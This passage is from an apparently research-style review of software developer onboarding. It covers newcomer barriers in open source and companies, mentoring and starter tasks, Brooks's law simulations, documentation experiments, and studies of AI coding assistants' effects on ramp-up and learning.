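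The result was a list of 58 barriers, 13 of them social. An earlier version by Gerosa, Redmiles and Steinmacher had 38 barriers in seven groups. Steinmacher (2015) divided the 58 into seven groups, and the later paper has six. The number of barriers depends on how finely they are divided, so the rise from 15 to 58 does not mean that the earlier studies missed three quarters of the problems.

The original five groups are still the ones that other researchers use most. Mahmoud, Nolte and Pfahl (2023), in *An Exploratory Study on the Evidence of Hackathons' Role in Solving OSS Newcomers' Challenges*, list examples of each:

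- Finding a way to start: a volunteer cannot find a suitable first task.
- Social interaction: a question on the mailing list gets a rude answer, or none.
- Newcomers' previous knowledge: a good programmer knows nothing about accounting and wants to help with accounting software.
- Documentation: the instructions describe an old version, or there are so many pages that nobody could read them all.
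- Technical hurdles: the code does not build on the volunteer's own computer.

Mahmoud and colleagues added barriers from seven later papers, including long submission procedures, time zones and fear of being judged. Some of these barriers concern mentors, who may have too many newcomers to look after or find it hard to switch between mentoring and their own work.

### Which barriers do later surveys confirm?

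A catalogue of barriers shows that someone has met each one, but not how many people have. For *Newcomer OSS-Candidates*, which followed beginners on GitHub, researchers asked participants to rate the five groups of barriers, and 27 replied. The most people, 22, agreed that finding a way to start was a barrier, while 18 agreed about technical hurdles and 16 about previous knowledge. Social interaction and documentation were the most disputed, with seven people rejecting each.

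This contrasts with Microsoft, where most new hires blamed documentation. One possible reason is that open-source contributors rarely meet, so they have to explain their projects in writing. Another is that the beginners had not got far enough to need much documentation. Eight of the 27 had never contributed to an open-source project, and someone who has not yet chosen a task is unlikely to be bothered by a missing description of the database.

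For *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023), Tan, Chen and colleagues read 1,065 comments on 43 of the most discussed "good first issues", small tasks that projects on GitHub label as suitable for newcomers. This method relies less on memory than asking newcomers to recall their difficulties. They identified 14 difficulties, such as not knowing whether somebody else was already working on a task, or not being able to reproduce the problem.

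They then surveyed newcomers, who rated how difficult each problem was, and experts (a project's most active contributors), who rated how often newcomers had it. Newcomers rated not knowing how to start and getting no response as the two most difficult problems. They considered small slips, such as typing errors and the wrong code style, relatively easy to deal with, but experts said these came up often. Only 11 newcomers and 32 experts replied, so the ratings are rough, but they suggest that newcomers may fail to mention a frequent problem because it does not bother them.

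Tan and colleagues also measured how long newcomers waited for replies, using a much larger set of about 48,000 closed tasks. When an expert replied after a newcomer had commented, half of the first replies came within 8.5 hours, but one in ten took more than 56 days. On about 10% of all the tasks, only newcomers commented. A slow or missing answer is therefore a barrier for a minority, which may be why people disagree so much about social interaction. The true share could be higher, because the researchers left out open tasks, some of which may be open because a newcomer asked a question and gave up waiting.

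AI tools have probably changed some of these barriers. Tan and colleagues' data end in March 2021 and Steinmacher's interviews are older, so neither covers how projects receive newcomers who submit changes written by an AI agent. Such a newcomer can submit a reasonable-looking change without knowing the programming language or much about the project, which should make it easier to start. But if many people do this, maintainers will have more changes to read from strangers, and may answer more slowly or trust newcomers less. None of the surveys above tested these inferences.

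### Sorting the barriers by what newcomers lack

The table below sorts the reported obstacles by the eight parts of project knowledge. This sorting is an interpretation, because the researchers used their own categories.

| Part of project knowledge | Obstacles reported in companies | Obstacles reported in open source |
|---|---|---|
| Access and working environment | Waiting for permissions and hardware; up to two weeks or so of setup | Code that does not build on the newcomer's computer |
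| Tools and technologies | New and unfamiliar tools | Not knowing the project's programming language |
| Architecture | A very large codebase | A complex architecture |
| Low-level design and runtime behaviour | Legacy code; code that depends on other people's work | Complex code; bugs that the newcomer cannot locate or reproduce |
| Design rationale and history | Knowledge that left with the original authors | Unclear comments in the code |
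| Product domain | A subject so complex that nobody knew all of it | No experience of the subject |
| Process and conventions | Not knowing which tests and forms the project requires | Long submission procedures; mistakes in code style |
| People and who knows what | Experts in another country; not knowing whom to ask | No answer; no mentor |

Documentation has no row of its own in the table because a gap in it can affect any of the eight parts. The table also omits finding a first task. This is the barrier with the strongest evidence in open source, but companies mostly solve it by assigning newcomers their work.

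Access permissions delayed newcomers at Microsoft in every group that replied. Permissions hardly come up in open-source projects, because anyone can download the code. Volunteers need permission to merge a change, but they ask for it much later.

Newcomers rarely mention design rationale by itself, although other developers do. In *Software Development at Microsoft Observed*, Venolia, DeLine and LaToza (2005) asked Microsoft developers in general about a list of possible problems. The most common was understanding the reasons behind a piece of code, which 66% agreed was a problem for them.

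Newcomers may mention design rationale less often because they do not notice that they are missing it. The newcomer in Yates and colleagues' recordings who replaced a colleague's hand-written function thought he was correcting an oversight, so he was unlikely to name design rationale if asked what was holding him up. Rastogi and colleagues' list did not include it, so new hires could have raised it only in the open questions.

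### New to the project, or new to everything?

A graduate who joins the payroll team is new to working life, the hospital group and the payroll system all at once. One way to tell which of these is causing a difficulty is to ask whether the difficulty would return if she later moved to another project with the same employer.

Much of what held up the graduates Begel and Simon observed probably would not hold up experienced developers. Third Bit's notes describe the graduates as naive about asking questions, dealing with bug reports and attending meetings, which most people learn to do in their first job. Even veterans have new things to learn when they change employers. Rastogi and colleagues point out that IBM and Microsoft mostly used different systems for storing code, so an experienced developer who moved from one to the other had to learn a new system. In open source, by contrast, a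 volunteer who has learned to link a pull request to an issue on GitHub can do the same in thousands of other projects.

Legacy code, dependencies between components, the subject of the software and the people to ask are different in each project, so developers face these obstacles again every time they move. Only some access is specific to a project. The payroll developer needs just one staff account, but each project may have its own test database with its own permissions. New hires at Microsoft suggested granting permissions to whole teams, so that each person would not have to find out which ones to request.

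The difficulty of setting up a working environment also seems to come partly from the project. Most of the developers Dagenais and colleagues interviewed already worked for IBM when they joined the project, but getting everything to run could still take weeks.

Comparing people who change teams within a company with people who are new to it would provide the best evidence. Ju and colleagues could have made this comparison, as 11 of their 32 developers had transferred from elsewhere in Microsoft and the other 21 were new hires. However, they report the two groups' experiences together, so readers cannot tell which problems only the new hires had.

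Some obstacles persist even for established members. Venolia and colleagues found that 61% of developers had trouble keeping track of changes elsewhere that affected their own code, although they worked on their projects all the time. An occasional reviewer would presumably find this harder, but these studies didn't include any.

### Who is missing from the answers, and how long the delays were

People who gave up are mostly missing from these studies. The Microsoft survey went only to developers who had stayed for at least six months, so it missed anyone who left sooner because of the obstacles. Few people probably leave a well-paid job over poor documentation, but the omission matters much more in open source, where so many people leave after a single contribution. Steinmacher and colleagues strengthened their catalogue by interviewing dropouts, but even a dropout has usually tried to contribute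 something. People who look at a project for an evening and never try to contribute leave almost no record.

Few of the studies report how much time an obstacle took. Rastogi and colleagues asked survey respondents only whether an effect was "moderate" or "strong". The main exception is setting up the working environment, which took one to two weeks in several reports and longer in some others. Setup may be easier to time than other obstacles because it has a clear end, when the program first runs.

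The time lost to missing documentation is harder to measure. Suppose the payroll newcomer cannot find out why the nightly job recalculates three months of pay. She searches the wiki for an hour, hesitates until after lunch and then writes to a colleague abroad, who replies the next morning. In a survey, she could blame the lost day on the documentation, the time zones or her own reluctance to ask, and each answer would be partly right.

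## Do mentors and starter tasks shorten the ramp-up, and what do they cost?

Newcomers with mentors contribute more in their first months than those without them, but part of the difference probably comes from who gets a mentor. Starter tasks (small pieces of real work chosen to help a newcomer learn) seem to build confidence, though none of the studies below compared ramp-up time with and without them. Mentoring and starter tasks both take up the time of people who already know the project. One well-known simulation of software projects assumes that training each newcomer takes a fifth of one person's working time.

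### What a mentor can tell a newcomer

Suppose the payroll newcomer notices that the tax function rounds down. She could search the issue tracker for an hour, or ask a mentor, who can tell her in a minute that the tax office requires it. The mentor can also send her to Tom in finance with a question about the union agreement, or look at her half-finished change and confirm that her approach is sound. No document can give her that confirmation, because its author did not know what she would try.

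Ju and colleagues interviewed developers at Microsoft, including 18 who had a mentor or "onboarding buddy", and 14 of those 18 found this person helpful. Mentors helped set up the working environment, introduced the team, answered questions and sometimes chose tasks. Newcomers also felt free to ask them questions that seemed stupid. Another developer got much the same benefit from an online channel where experienced colleagues answered questions quickly. Some of the value of a mentor may come from having a place where questions are welcome.

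In comments that Tan and colleagues collected from open-source projects, experts told newcomers the purpose of a task, named the files to change, suggested examples to copy and warned about side effects. One expert explained that the goal was to remove a home-made version of a standard function, which was slower than the original. Another pointed out that an existing function did not cover lists or records, so the newcomer would need to write a new one. The first explanation is design rationale and the second is low-level design, which the newcomers at IBM needed most and rarely found in writing.

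A mentor who can't answer a newcomer's question may know someone who can. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly* argues that the key to making new employees productive is helping them build a network of co-workers who can give them information. The advice is for employees in general, but it fits software projects, where newcomers report not knowing whom to ask.

### Students with mentors in open-source projects

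In the first half of 2013, Facebook ran a programme that placed about 120 university students in nine open-source projects. It began with a three-day hackathon, where mentors from the projects introduced the students to the code, tools and procedures. The students then worked from their home universities in teams of four to eight. Their mentors pointed them to small tasks at first, reviewed their code and joined online meetings.

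Fagerholm, Guinea and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Mentoring and Project Characteristics for Onboarding in Open Source*, followed the students in four of the projects for 16 weeks and compared them with a random sample of developers who had joined the same projects without the programme. They counted time from the start of the programme for the students and from one week before the first commit for the others.

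| Project | Commits by mentored students | Commits by comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin KJ2K | 11 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Phabricator | 26 | 11 | 2.4 |
| Ruby on Rails | 40 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Socket.IO | 21 | 9 | 2.3 |
| All four | 98 | 42 | 2.3 |

The paper describes the students' contribution as about three times larger, but its figures give a ratio of 2.3. The difference was statistically significant, but the test seems to have compared the two groups week by week. It therefore shows that the students were consistently ahead over these 16 weeks, but provides little evidence about whether other students or projects would show the same lead.

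Mentoring may not be the only reason for the students' results. Their universities had selected them, and Fagerholm and colleagues accept that they may have been better than average. The programme was also part of their studies, which gave them a reason to keep going, while a volunteer can fix one bug and leave. The comparison group excluded the most active contributors, including any ordinary newcomers who had done exceptionally well. The students also had the hackathon, so even a fair comparison would measure the effect of the whole programme rather than mentoring alone.

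The students were at a disadvantage because their 16 weeks included the time they spent learning before their first commit. But the results are totals for each group, and the paper does not give the size of the comparison group. If that group was smaller than the group of students, the difference per person was smaller than it appears from the totals.

With two teams on each project, ninety-eight commits is also only one and a half to three per student in almost four months. The students began contributing sooner than the others, but the study provides no evidence that they reached full productivity sooner.

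Both the mentored students and the comparison group made the most commits on Ruby on Rails, the oldest and largest of the four projects. Fagerholm and colleagues suggest, based on the students' commits, that mentoring may have a greater effect in mature projects. But the ratio between the two groups' commits was almost the same in every project, so Rails seems to have been easier for anyone to contribute to.

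Ouf and Guizani found a smaller advantage when they compared matched groups of newcomers. Those who joined through organised events, some of which provide mentors, became core contributors only about a quarter more often than those who joined independently. The matching may understate the benefit, so the true effect of a mentor could lie anywhere between this result and the earlier, larger one.

### Informal help on small tasks

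Most help in open source is less organised than this. About 70% of the "good first issues" that Tan and colleagues studied had comments from experts, typically two comments from one expert. To find out whether this help mattered, they used a statistical model to compare 1,020 tasks solved by newcomers with 1,020 solved by more experienced developers.

Tasks with the usual two expert comments had about 30% higher odds of being among those that newcomers solved than tasks with none. At five comments the advantage was gone, probably because difficult tasks need more discussion. These estimates come from a model in which tasks with any expert comment have about twice the odds, but the odds fall as the number of expert comments grows. (The paper reports the doubling as a 71% increase, but its coefficient of 0.71 is on a logarithmic scale, and e^0.71 is about 2.) The estimates assume that the researchers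 added one to each comment count and used natural logarithms.

Comments and success may also be linked because a newcomer's progress leads experts to comment. An expert usually has to review a working solution after a newcomer submits it, and the researchers counted comments on pull requests as well as on the task itself, so some experts commented because the newcomer had almost succeeded.

The second result looks worse for mentors. Of the 1,020 newcomers who solved a task, 524 contributed again, and the odds of this were about half as high if an expert had been involved. Two friendly comments seem unlikely to have driven people away. Tan and colleagues think that newcomers who manage alone tend to be more able and more willing, and so were more likely to stay anyway. Their model explained very little of why people stayed or left, so the cause remains uncertain.

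The evidence from companies is also indirect. For example, Rastogi and colleagues found in 2017 that former interns and new hires close to the core development team had an early lead over other new hires. Sitting near the core team makes it easier to ask questions, which is one benefit of having a mentor, and former interns have done part of their ramp-up before their first day. But employers tend to hire their better interns, so selection could explain some of the interns' lead.

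### Starter tasks and three ways to choose them

Ju and colleagues interviewed 15 managers and the 32 developers about the tasks that newcomers receive. The developers described 61 tasks in enough detail to analyse, and 41 of them led to learning. Fourteen developers valued a manager who explained a task's purpose and how it fitted into the whole before they started, and some who had started without this explanation struggled.

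Finishing a task made newcomers more confident because it showed that they could do something useful for the team. Slow progress made them less confident, even when they knew that nobody expected them to finish soon. Tasks also helped newcomers get to know their colleagues. Of the 38 tasks where social contact came up in discussion, 29 strengthened the developer's ties with the team. Work that involved several teams created more contacts, but newcomers also had to wait more for other people, which discouraged them.

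The managers chose tasks in three ways. Twelve used what Ju and colleagues call the simple-complex strategy, in which tasks gradually become harder. One manager gave newcomers simple bugs or configuration changes in the first week and small features for the next two or three weeks. The newcomers then spent three to nine months becoming expert in one area before designing new features. Newcomers on this path learn steadily and succeed often, but the team has to find suitable tasks and wait longer for help with its most urgent work.

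With the priority-first strategy, newcomers take whatever task is most urgent. They are useful to the team at once, but eight of the twelve developers who had started this way found their tasks challenging, and one said she had no confidence when she received an urgent task. Another enjoyed it because his colleagues were too busy and focused to mind mistakes or questions. Both managers who used this strategy had newcomers work in pairs with an experienced developer, so it still took up experienced developers' time.

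The third strategy is exploration-based. The manager assigns a loosely defined problem, such as prototyping a new tool. This gives experienced developers freedom and a part of the project to own, but it is riskier for juniors, who may go a long time without finishing anything. One junior developer on such a task had delivered nothing by the time of the interview and felt under pressure because colleagues delivered so often. However, an experienced developer had not delivered anything either.

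Only two of the 15 managers said they used priority-first, but 12 of the 32 developers had started that way. The two groups may have come from different teams, or managers may have described their plan while developers described what happened when the team was busy. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the managers who replied said they used simple-complex for juniors and 49% said they used it for seniors, but fewer than 5% of those invited replied.

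None of this shows which strategy gives the shortest ramp-up. The developers had joined their teams within the previous three months, so many were probably still learning. Ju and colleagues call for experiments to compare the three strategies. Quick success with a starter task is also poor evidence of a quick ramp-up, since new hires at Microsoft who made their first check-in early did not catch up any sooner after that.

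### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks' law. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) explains the reasoning before arguing against it. New staff are not productive at first, and the people who train them get less of their own work done. Everyone also spends more time coordinating, because developers cannot divide a software project into fully independent pieces. If the deadline is close, the project may lose more work than the newcomers contribute.

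Tarek Abdel-Hamid turned similar reasoning into a computer simulation in his 1984 doctoral thesis. The model draws on 27 interviews with project managers in five organisations and on published research, as Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1988), in *On the Portability of Quantitative Software Estimation Models*, explain. It divides the staff into newcomers and experienced developers, and newcomers move into the second group as they learn. Han (1997), in *Using System Dynamics in Business Simulation Training Games*, lists the equations, which include these assumptions:

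- A newcomer needs 80 working days on average, or 16 weeks, to become an experienced member.
- Until then, a newcomer produces half as much as an experienced member.
- Training takes up 0.2 of a person's working time for each newcomer.
- A team made up only of newcomers makes twice as many errors per task as an experienced team.
- Communication takes up 6% of everyone's time in a team of ten and 24% in a team of twenty.

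On these figures, a newcomer produces 0.5 of an experienced member's output and training them takes up 0.2, so the project gains 0.3 from the first day. Errors and communication reduce this gain, but training alone never turns it into a loss.

### When does a newcomer start to pay off?

Letting output grow over time is more realistic, since few people produce half of a colleague's output on their first morning. Suppose the payroll newcomer starts at zero and improves steadily until she works at full speed on day 80. Her average output over the period is still one half, as in the model, and training her still takes 0.2 of a person's time each day. Her net contribution on day *t* is *t*/80 − 0.2.

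| Working day | Her output that day | Training cost that day | Net contribution that day | Running total, in person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 32 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +24 |

The new hire's daily contribution turns positive after day 16, but the team doesn't make up for the earlier losses until day 32. Hiring her therefore delays the project if the deadline is less than 32 working days away and helps if it is later.

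The break-even day is twice the product of two assumed numbers, the share of the trainer's time spent on training and the length of the ramp-up, or 2 × 0.2 × 80 = 32. In the large project that Zhou and Mockus studied, task counts took up to a year to level off. With a ramp-up of 240 working days, the team would not break even until working day 96, more than four months after the newcomer joined.

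Communication pushes the date back further. If she is the eleventh member of the payroll team, everyone's communication time rises in the model from 6% to 7.5%. Her daily contribution then turns positive around day 29, and the team breaks even around day 58. Any errors she makes would add to the delay.

In the example, the newcomer makes up for the effort spent on training by working on the project every day afterwards. An occasional reviewer might need a maintainer's help at every visit and would have less time to make up for it. This is an inference, because the model doesn't include occasional reviewers.

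### Does adding people really delay a project?

In Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulation, hiring late increased the total work but did not delay the project. Under a fairly cautious hiring policy, the simulated project took 430 working days and 3,795 person-days of work. When managers stayed willing to hire until much closer to the end, it finished 13% sooner, in 373 days, but took 14% more work, at 4,322 person-days.

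Training was also a smaller burden than communication, the other one Brooks described. In another run, every team member worked half-time on the project, so it needed twice as many people. The total cost rose by 22%, with about nine tenths of the increase coming from communication and a tenth from training. Team size therefore matters a great deal in this model. If five people joined a team of twenty, output would hardly rise even after they were fully trained, because communication would take 37.5% of everyone's time.

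These results depend on the numbers put into the model. McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development*, a student exercise on the same subject, assumes that ramp-up takes only 20 days and that newcomers produce two thirds as much as experienced staff. In Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, the rates at which people left, joined and learned the job could raise a simulated project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. A wrong guess about how fast newcomers learn could therefore change the results considerably.

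In *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, Abdel-Hamid (1990) tested the model on a NASA satellite software project. The launch date left little room for delay, so the managers hired heavily near the end. The project took 380 working days instead of the planned 320, and 2,200 person-days instead of 1,100. The simulation closely reproduced these results, which is encouraging for the model as a whole but does not confirm any single assumption, such as the fifth of a person's time allotted to training.

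The NASA project also shows why Brooks's law is hard to test. It hired people late and finished late, as the law predicts, but the software had also grown from an estimated 16,000 instructions to 24,400. The project might have finished even later without the extra people.

McConnell's first objection is that managers usually compare a late project with its original schedule, which was often far too optimistic, so they can't tell what would have happened without the new staff. His second is that managers seldom know how close a project is to being finished. A team that expects to finish in three weeks refuses help because there is no time to train anyone, and six months later it is still working and wishes it had accepted.

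McConnell's third objection is that Brooks's law exaggerates how much time training takes. In Brooks's example, three people work for two months, then two more join, and each newcomer needs a month of training. McConnell finds this absurd, because three people could hardly have produced enough in two months to take a newcomer a month to learn. His objection is fair for a new project but much weaker for old software like Ericsson's.

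A 2019 article in Communications of the ACM similarly criticized Brooks's law. Thirty-six developers cannot finish in a month a job that takes three developers a year, but that does not mean every extra person causes a delay. McConnell accepts that every project eventually reaches a point where new staff do more harm than good, but he thinks it comes later than Brooks claimed and that good documentation and a clear design delay it further.

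### Who should do the mentoring?

A team can also limit the disruption by having one experienced member take all the newcomers' questions, so that the others can work undisturbed. A reader's comment on The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks law* (2014) describes this method, which comes from a book by Harrison and Coplien. The newcomers get tasks that are almost simple enough for them to do alone. This is practical advice rather than a tested result, and it works only if the experienced member knows the whole project well.

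Tan and colleagues mapped who had helped whom in 275 open-source projects and found that in nearly 30% of them, mostly smaller and younger ones, a single expert helped most of the newcomers. They found no sign that newcomers solved more or fewer tasks under this arrangement than under others. But if that expert leaves, the project loses its main mentor and probably much of its unwritten knowledge.

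## Do documentation and AI explanations shorten the ramp-up?

Documentation and AI assistants can help newcomers with their first changes, but none of the studies below followed newcomers until they worked as well as established members. In experiments, people with good documentation understood an unfamiliar program faster or made fewer mistakes on difficult changes. Newcomers seem to reach their first pull request sooner with AI assistants, but people who let the AI do the work often learn less.

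### Changing a program with and without documentation

In an experiment published in 1997, Eirik Tryggeseth asked more than 30 people to plan a change to an uncommented 2,700-line C++ program. Everyone received the code, a presentation, a demonstration and a sample of input and output. Half also received the requirements, design documents, test report and user manual. According to HCi, a consultancy that sells documentation services, the people without documents spent 21.5% longer understanding the code, which means the documents cut that time by about 18%. The people who had them also understood the program better and designed better changes.

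Skilled programmers gained the most from the documents. Without them, good and weak programmers did equally badly, according to HCi's summary. An experienced new hire might therefore benefit more from the same design document than a graduate would. But participants only outlined the change, so the experiment did not show whether their finished code would have worked.

In *The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance*, Arisholm, Briand and colleagues (2005) had students write the code as well. They tested UML, a standard set of diagrams showing a program's parts and how they call each other. All the students had commented code and a written description of the system, and some also had the diagrams. The students worked on two small programs of about 300 to 350 lines, one for a cash machine and one for a hot drinks machine.

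Twenty students took part in Oslo. The diagrams made little difference on the three easier tasks. The hardest task was to make the drinks machine check that it had all the ingredients. Eight of the nine students with diagrams succeeded at it, compared with five of the eleven without.

The same task showed no such difference in Ottawa, where about 78 students took part. The diagrams helped on an even harder task, which was to let customers design their own drink. Students who used them passed two to three more of the twelve tests on average. None of them made a wrong change to the program's design, while about 41% of the students without diagrams made at least one. The students with diagrams also spent more than 20 minutes less changing the code, but they used the time saved to update the diagrams.

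These Ottawa results leave out 11 students who had diagrams but did not hand in updated ones, because they had mostly relied on the code. Removing students only from the group with diagrams may have inflated that group's results, since students who complete every part of an assignment may do better anyway. The two groups still had similar grades after the removal, which is some reassurance. A team that hands out diagrams without checking that anyone uses them should probably expect a smaller benefit.

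In *A realistic empirical evaluation of the costs and benefits of UML* (2008), professional developers made changes to a real system, and their changes were 54% more correct on average when they had diagrams. They also took 14% longer with diagrams because they had to update them, though a difference of that size could easily have been chance.

Except for Tryggeseth's, the experiments mostly found that documents made changes more reliable but not quicker. His figure covers only the time people spent understanding the code. The Ottawa students also saved time on the hardest task, until they had to update the diagrams. A newcomer whose colleagues already keep the documents up to date gets the benefit without having to do the updating, but the colleagues still have to spend time on it.

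It is hard to say how large the benefit would be on a real project. A developer can read 300 lines of code in an afternoon, so diagrams might help much more with 300,000 lines, though they would also be harder to keep accurate.

### What documents cover and what they leave out

In *An Empirical Investigation on Documentation Usage Patterns in Maintenance Tasks*, Bavota, Canfora and colleagues (2013) recorded how 33 students used documents. The students had to work out which parts of a school's administration system they would need to change for eight tasks. The system had 23,000 lines of code, and its documentation included descriptions of what users do with it and several kinds of diagram.

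The students spent 72% of their time in the source code. When they consulted documents, they most often chose sequence diagrams, which show the order in which components call each other. They opened these in 72% of the tasks, compared with 60% for diagrams of the program's structure and 33% for descriptions of what users do. Sequence diagrams describe runtime behaviour, which the newcomers at IBM also needed information about.

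Even when a diagram had shown them what to change, students went back to the code to make sure. Bavota and colleagues suggest that the students did not fully trust the documents. The diagrams may have helped them find the right place, but they still had to read the code there.

Reading documentation also takes time, and on a small task it may take more time than it saves. Shape of Code's *Performance impact of comments on tasks taking a few minutes* (2021) reanalysed an experiment with three versions of the same small programs. Comments that documented the code slowed people down by about 30 seconds on tasks that took 205 seconds on average. People took no longer with comments about the implementation than with no comments. A newcomer who will spend months on a project has much longer to benefit from what she reads.

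Documents are better suited to project knowledge that changes fairly slowly and that writers can predict newcomers will need. In the payroll system, a page on how to set up the test database, an overview of the main components, or a summary of the union agreement would help every newcomer.

Low-level design changes more often and has far more detail, which may be why teams at IBM so often left it undocumented. Documents also tend to omit who knows what and which parts of the code are only temporary. Arisholm and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which UML diagrams gave too little support for describing the software's subject matter.

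Written design rationale may not help a newcomer who has no reason to look for it. The reason for the payroll system's odd tax rounding is in the issue tracker, but she would look there only if she suspected the rounding was deliberate. She would see a comment beside the code anyway, but would probably miss a separate page on design decisions.

### When the documents are out of date

The experiments with diagrams compared accurate documents with none, but newcomers often get documents that are only partly accurate. In *A Pilot Experiment to Quantify the Effect of Documentation Accuracy* (2013), Leotta, Ricca and colleagues gave 21 students two programs of 14,000 and 17,000 lines. Each student made four changes to one program using recent diagrams and four to the other using older, less accurate ones.

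Students completed 15% more correct tasks per minute with the more accurate diagrams. The overall difference was statistically significant, but of the individual tasks, only the fourth showed a significant difference. On the first two, students did slightly worse on average with the more accurate diagrams. Leotta and colleagues think the first three tasks may have been too simple for the diagrams to matter, which would match the results from Oslo and Ottawa.

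Neither version was very accurate. In one program, the code contained only 11 of the 30 classes (its basic building blocks) shown in the older diagrams and 28 of the 43 shown in the newer ones. The experiment therefore compared bad documents with somewhat better ones. It had no group without documents, so it does not show whether the bad ones were worse than having none.

An outdated page can do more damage than a missing one if the reader believes it. Suppose the payroll wiki still says that the nightly job recalculates one month of pay, although someone extended this to three months last year. A newcomer who reads the page may test her change on a single month and conclude that it works, whereas without the page she would have asked a colleague or read the code.

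### Onboarding tools and a portal for volunteers

Researchers have also built software to guide newcomers. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (Santos, Felizardo and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 studies of such tools, all published by 2023. The most common tools were recommendation systems, which suggest, for example, a first task, a mentor or a relevant file. Researchers had tested most of the tools in laboratory experiments, and many of the barriers newcomers report had no tool to address them.

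FLOSScoach, one of the tools in the review, is a web portal that gathers the information a volunteer needs to start contributing to an open-source project. Steinmacher and colleagues designed it around their catalogue of barriers. In an evaluation with 65 students, published in 2016, it helped them orient themselves, follow the contribution process and feel more confident. It did little to help with technical hurdles, such as getting the program running and understanding the code.

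Some tools draw pictures of the code, for example as a city in which each building stands for a part of the program. In *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding*, Padoan, de Souza Santos and Medeiros (2024) surveyed 41 practitioners and interviewed seven, and found that they did not systematically include such tools in onboarding, partly because they knew little about them.

### AI assistants and the first pull request

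An AI assistant can read code and answer questions about it even without documentation. At IBM, newcomers had to ask a colleague "When is this method called?", but they could now ask the assistant first. This may help newcomers who are afraid of looking slow or whose experts work in another time zone. But if nobody wrote down the reason for a piece of code, the assistant can at best guess it.

The most direct field data on AI and ramp-up come from Microsoft. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for measuring the work of tens of thousands of developers. It reports that FirstMate, an AI onboarding tool, cut the time to a newcomer's first pull request by 65%.

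That is a large effect on an early milestone. Suppose the payroll newcomer needs 240 working days to ramp up and would normally open her first pull request on day 20. A 65% cut would move that to day 7. If everything afterwards took as long as before, she would finish ramping up 13 days, or about 5%, sooner. The tool might speed up later learning too, but we can't tell that from the time to a first pull request.

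Houck and colleagues write that a full account of their methods is beyond the paper's scope, so readers cannot judge whether the newcomers who used FirstMate were otherwise similar to those who did not, or whether the two groups had similar first tasks.

*EngThrive* also describes a simpler way to bring the first pull request forward. One organisation within Microsoft gave new hires a trivial change on their first day, such as fixing a typo. These hires got started 30% faster and completed 23% more pull requests over 12 months. Houck and colleagues argue that the content of the change hardly matters, because submitting any change requires a newcomer to set up the working environment, find the right file and go through a review.

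Rastogi and colleagues found at the same company that an early first check-in did not predict a quick ramp-up afterwards. Both findings can hold, because that study compared individuals, while the organisation that assigned trivial changes got everyone started earlier. The organisation may also have taken more care over onboarding in other ways, which could explain part of the 23%. A count of pull requests, like a count of closed tasks, is a poor measure of how difficult or important the work is.

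If Houck and colleagues are right that trivial changes help newcomers by giving them practice, a newcomer may gain little from an early first pull request when an AI agent sets up the environment, finds the file and submits the change. Their study did not test this.

### Producing more code

Many well-known trials of AI assistants measured output, which is easier to measure than ramp-up. In an early trial, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a small web server as fast as they could (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster. But the task was self-contained, so the result doesn't show whether Copilot helps developers learn an existing project.

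Later workplace trials of Copilot involved nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. According to a summary by Larridin, which sells software for measuring the effect of AI on developers, access to Copilot raised output by about 26% overall. Developers newer to their company gained 27 to 39%, compared with 8 to 13% for those who had been there longer.

The researchers called these estimates noisy, and the differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant, so the results do not establish that AI helps newcomers most. "Short tenure" at Microsoft meant anything below the median, which was between two and four years, so it would have included someone who had worked on the same product for eighteen months. The trials did not measure onboarding time.

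Writing code also takes up only about 15% of an average developer's day, according to Houck and colleagues. If an assistant cut that time by 56%, it would save about 8% of the day. A newcomer who spends most of the week reading code and waiting for permissions would save even less time on writing code, though an assistant could also help with the reading.

Participants in *Echoes of AI* (2025) said that AI made it easier to get started with unfamiliar technologies, and AI users had a 30.7% shorter median time on the first task. This is relevant only to the part of ramp-up that concerns tools and technologies, which gave the newcomers at IBM relatively little trouble.

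Some vendors claim AI halves onboarding time, but these claims are poor evidence for the same reasons that vendors' estimates of ramp-up time are. Even Larridin, itself a vendor, says research has not yet proved that AI coding tools shorten onboarding.

### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for making a program do several things at once. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

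The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap of either size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The AI users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. But they all completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. Those four had less chance to learn what the quiz covered, so the gap in quiz scores might have been wider if everyone had finished.

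The two groups differed most on the debugging questions, which asked them to find and explain errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them by themselves, which probably gave them useful practice at debugging. The groups differed least on questions about what a piece of code does.

The experiment lasted about an hour and dealt with a library, so applying its results to a whole project is an inference. A newcomer to the payroll project will work with the pay calculator repeatedly and may learn later what she missed the first time. On the other hand, the assistant in the experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and responded only when prompted. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which need less input.

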